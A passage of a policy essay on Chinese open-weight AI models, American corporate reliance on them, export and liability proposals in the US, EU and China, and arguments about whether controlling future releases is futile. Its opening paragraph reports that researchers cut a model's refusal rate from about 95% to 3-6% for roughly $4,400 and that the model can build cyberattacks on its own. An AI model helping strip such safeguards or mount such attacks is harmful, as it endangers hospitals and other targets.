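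Z.ai's newest open-weight model at the time of the House report is more worrying. An American AI company reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds from the same report that researchers cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The model's weights are already public. Stopping the next release would help hospitals only if they used the extra time to repair the flaws this model can find.

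### Who depends on the next release?

American companies have quickly come to rely on Chinese models. In early 2025, less than 10% of the tokens that American companies processed through OpenRouter went to Chinese models, and about 80% went to American ones. By July 2026, the Chinese share was about 58%, according to Wallstreetcn.

These figures don't measure either country's share of the whole market. OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines, so Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers would not appear. The data would also leave out anything that OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly. Yicai adds that foreign models remain highly competitive when customers pay for difficult, valuable work.

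Each day, Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, IANS reports. Airbnb had earlier said that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). Both statements could be true if the company uses AI in many other places. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

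The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, fear a repeat of the problem with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that removing Chinese AI models would also take several years and cost billions.

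In their foreword, though, the chairmen use "years" for the general pattern they illustrate with Huawei and ZTE. They write that replacing models derived from Chinese ones can take "months of work". DoorDash told them it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could take years if nobody knows which products contain them, or if companies build far more on them first. The chairmen's evidence supports "years" better as a warning about the future than as a description of 2026.

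These companies could also carry on for a while without new models. If Beijing banned all new releases, Airbnb could keep using its current version of Qwen to answer guests while it looked for a replacement. It would lose later improvements and gradually fall behind competitors with newer models.

It is less certain that the delivery company would find a good American model. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest American open-weight model in the latest ranking the committees reviewed came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Eleven days after the chairmen published their report, Amazon released Ergo, which was about three months behind the best Chinese open model. That lag would be inconvenient for a delivery company but hardly a crisis. The chairmen's stronger argument is that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A Chinese developer can't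 change the licence of a model that someone already has, but it can set more demanding terms for its next model.

### What can other governments do about the flow?

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The rule applied at first to models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls*. It excluded published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this exclusion broad enough to leave most open-source AI development outside the controls.

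According to Gradient Flow, the reasoning behind the exemption is that restrictions on closed weights achieve less if equally capable open models exist. That is sensible for models that are already public, but the rule also exempted models that nobody had yet released. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The new administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

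In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for more American open models. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a shift away from closed models and notes that China's plan also supports open ones. Companies can now voluntarily show the government their closed models before release. The framework for these reviews states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

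American officials took a harder line on Chinese models in the summer of 2026. Lawfare reported that the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It was also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table" and compared using models built on stolen American technology to using counterfeit goods. But OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* noted that models are harder to block than cars, because officials can't stop a download at a port.

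*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese lab on the list over distillation. In November the House chairmen proposed narrower measures that would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a few waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The measures would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

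| Measure | Effect on published models | Effect on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lab on the Entity List | None | Slower training, if the lab loses supplies it can't replace |
| Make American hosts liable | Harder to use in the United States | The same |
| Ban Chinese models from federal work | Agencies and contractors must replace them | Fewer American users |
| Require an AI bill of materials | Buyers can find derivative models | The same |
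| Require licences for American releases | None | Could stop American releases, but no others |

The Entity List may not do much to stop publication. Z.ai was already on it when it released the model that alarmed the House chairmen. A listing can deny a lab American chips, but the lab doesn't need American permission to upload its weights, and a shortage of chips can make publishing more attractive.

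The government has more power over American developers, though how much is unclear. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Washington had no legal tool for regulating published weights, and cited Chinese scholars who expect American law to treat an upload to Hugging Face as publication. Before Meta publishes a model, the Commerce Department could perhaps send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The department would have a stronger argument than in Anthropic's case that something was leaving the country, since foreigners would receive the whole file, but Meta might reply that the rules don't cover material it is making public.

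The EU relies on duties for developers, such as the requirement in Article 53 of its AI Act to document general-purpose models. Constantin explains that genuinely open-source models are exempt from part of that article unless they carry systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B each took at most half that many. The strongest open models of 2026 are much larger, and many probably exceed the threshold.

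A developer that loses the exemption can still publish, but it must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, which is harder once other people hold the weights. A strict regulator could enforce that duty in a way that seriously hinders publication, while a lenient one might accept a report. Some companies may not qualify for the exemption anyway. Muse Spark Open, for example, has a licence that limits commercial use, so it may not count as open source.

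None of these governments can stop the flow of strong open models alone, but China and the United States together could stop most of it, because nearly all their developers are Chinese or American. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for an agreement, because neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have dangerous tools. American media had reported that misuse of open-source tools was on the agenda for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments would still need to agree on which models are too dangerous and trust each other not to make exceptions, while each also wants its own open models to spread.

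### Zuckerberg's objection and the replies

In his August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that restricting access to foreign open models would not be "an effective solution". Nolan reports that Zuckerberg would rather help American open models compete.

Whether he is right depends on the problem. An American ban would do almost nothing about a gang in another country that downloads GLM-5.3. It would do much more to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, because Airbnb and its cloud providers obey American law. Zuckerberg's position is more credible than some of his others, since Meta competes with Chinese open models and might gain customers from a ban. But a ban could also hurt Meta, which had reportedly used Qwen in training its own models and might later face similar rules against its own weights.

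Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations agreed with him and signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, saying that companies across many industries benefit from lower AI costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lower costs are a good reason not to ban open models everywhere, but a weaker reason to let an untested one help run a power station, where the operator would save money while a failure would hurt everyone else.

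Like Zuckerberg, the House chairmen want a national effort to build American open models, but they don't think that would be enough. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always neglect security to save money at the start. DoorDash's list of 25 model families shows how easily engineers adopt free models, but it doesn't show that the company was careless about checking them.

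Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't justify exempting them from safety rules. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Such a rule would apply before the weights are published, while the developer can still decide not to release them.

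Bessent also objects on trade grounds. He warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", meaning that Chinese labs copy American models and then undercut them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still want to pay for the best models, and that if customers switch, this is ordinary competition. But a company might fail to recover the cost of developing a model that customers value highly if a free near-equivalent appears three months later. It would then matter how much of that near-equivalent came from copying, and the public evidence on this is incomplete.

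### When is "open models already exist" a good argument?

The argument that control is futile often begins with the stock. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Anyone can already download a model with a certain ability.
2. No new rule can remove every copy.
3. So a rule against publishing other models with that ability would achieve nothing.

Blocking a model's release would protect almost nobody if the model is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, no cheaper to run and no easier to use, because those abilities are already public. All three conditions matter. A model that matched GLM-5.3's hacking ability but ran on an ordinary laptop would give that ability to many more people, even if it scored no higher on any test.

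The argument goes wrong when people extend it to the next model. Nobody can download that model yet, so the first premise becomes a prediction that somebody will publish one. If the people making the prediction are the ones who publish, the argument is circular, because they are citing their own future decisions as a reason not to limit those decisions.

We can test for this by ignoring the releases the speakers control, and any others those would cause, and looking at what is left.

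| Who argues that a limit would be futile | What would still become public without them |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, about abilities that Kimi K3 already has | Kimi K3, which is public |
| Moonshot alone, about its next model | Probably an equivalent from another lab within a few months |
| All the Chinese labs | Perhaps an American equivalent some months later |
| All the Chinese and American labs | Very little near the frontier, unless someone new enters |

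Alibaba's argument in the first row is fine, and Moonshot's is fairly good. The arguments in the last two rows are much weaker, although they use almost the same words. A trade association that represents most of the publishers can't simply reuse an argument that would work for one of its members.

Just Security argues that if the United States shut down open-weight work at home, the spread would continue with Chinese models. This argument isn't circular as advice to Washington acting alone, because an American official can't control what DeepSeek publishes. But a Chinese official could say the same about American models. Each would be partly right, but each would be permitting releases because the other does. An agreement between them is valuable because it would remove that excuse from both sides at once.

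Governments can create the same circularity in law by exempting published models from controls. The US rule of January 2025 would have exempted models as soon as their developers published them, and the Chinese ministries' Announcement No. 48 also excludes already published weights from the proposed controls. Both exemptions make sense for weights that are already public, because licensing a file that everybody has would be pointless. But a lab that expects a limit can rush to publish its model before the limit applies, and the model then counts as evidence that the limit came too late.

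This circularity can also build gradually. Suppose that a company publishes a new model every three months, and that each finds 5% more software flaws than the best model already public. Each time, the company can correctly say that the new model adds very little. After three years and twelve releases, the latest model finds about 1.8 times (1.05<sup>12</sup>) as many flaws as the best model that was public at the start. To notice this, a regulator would have to compare each model with what would have been public if the company had stopped releasing models three years earlier.
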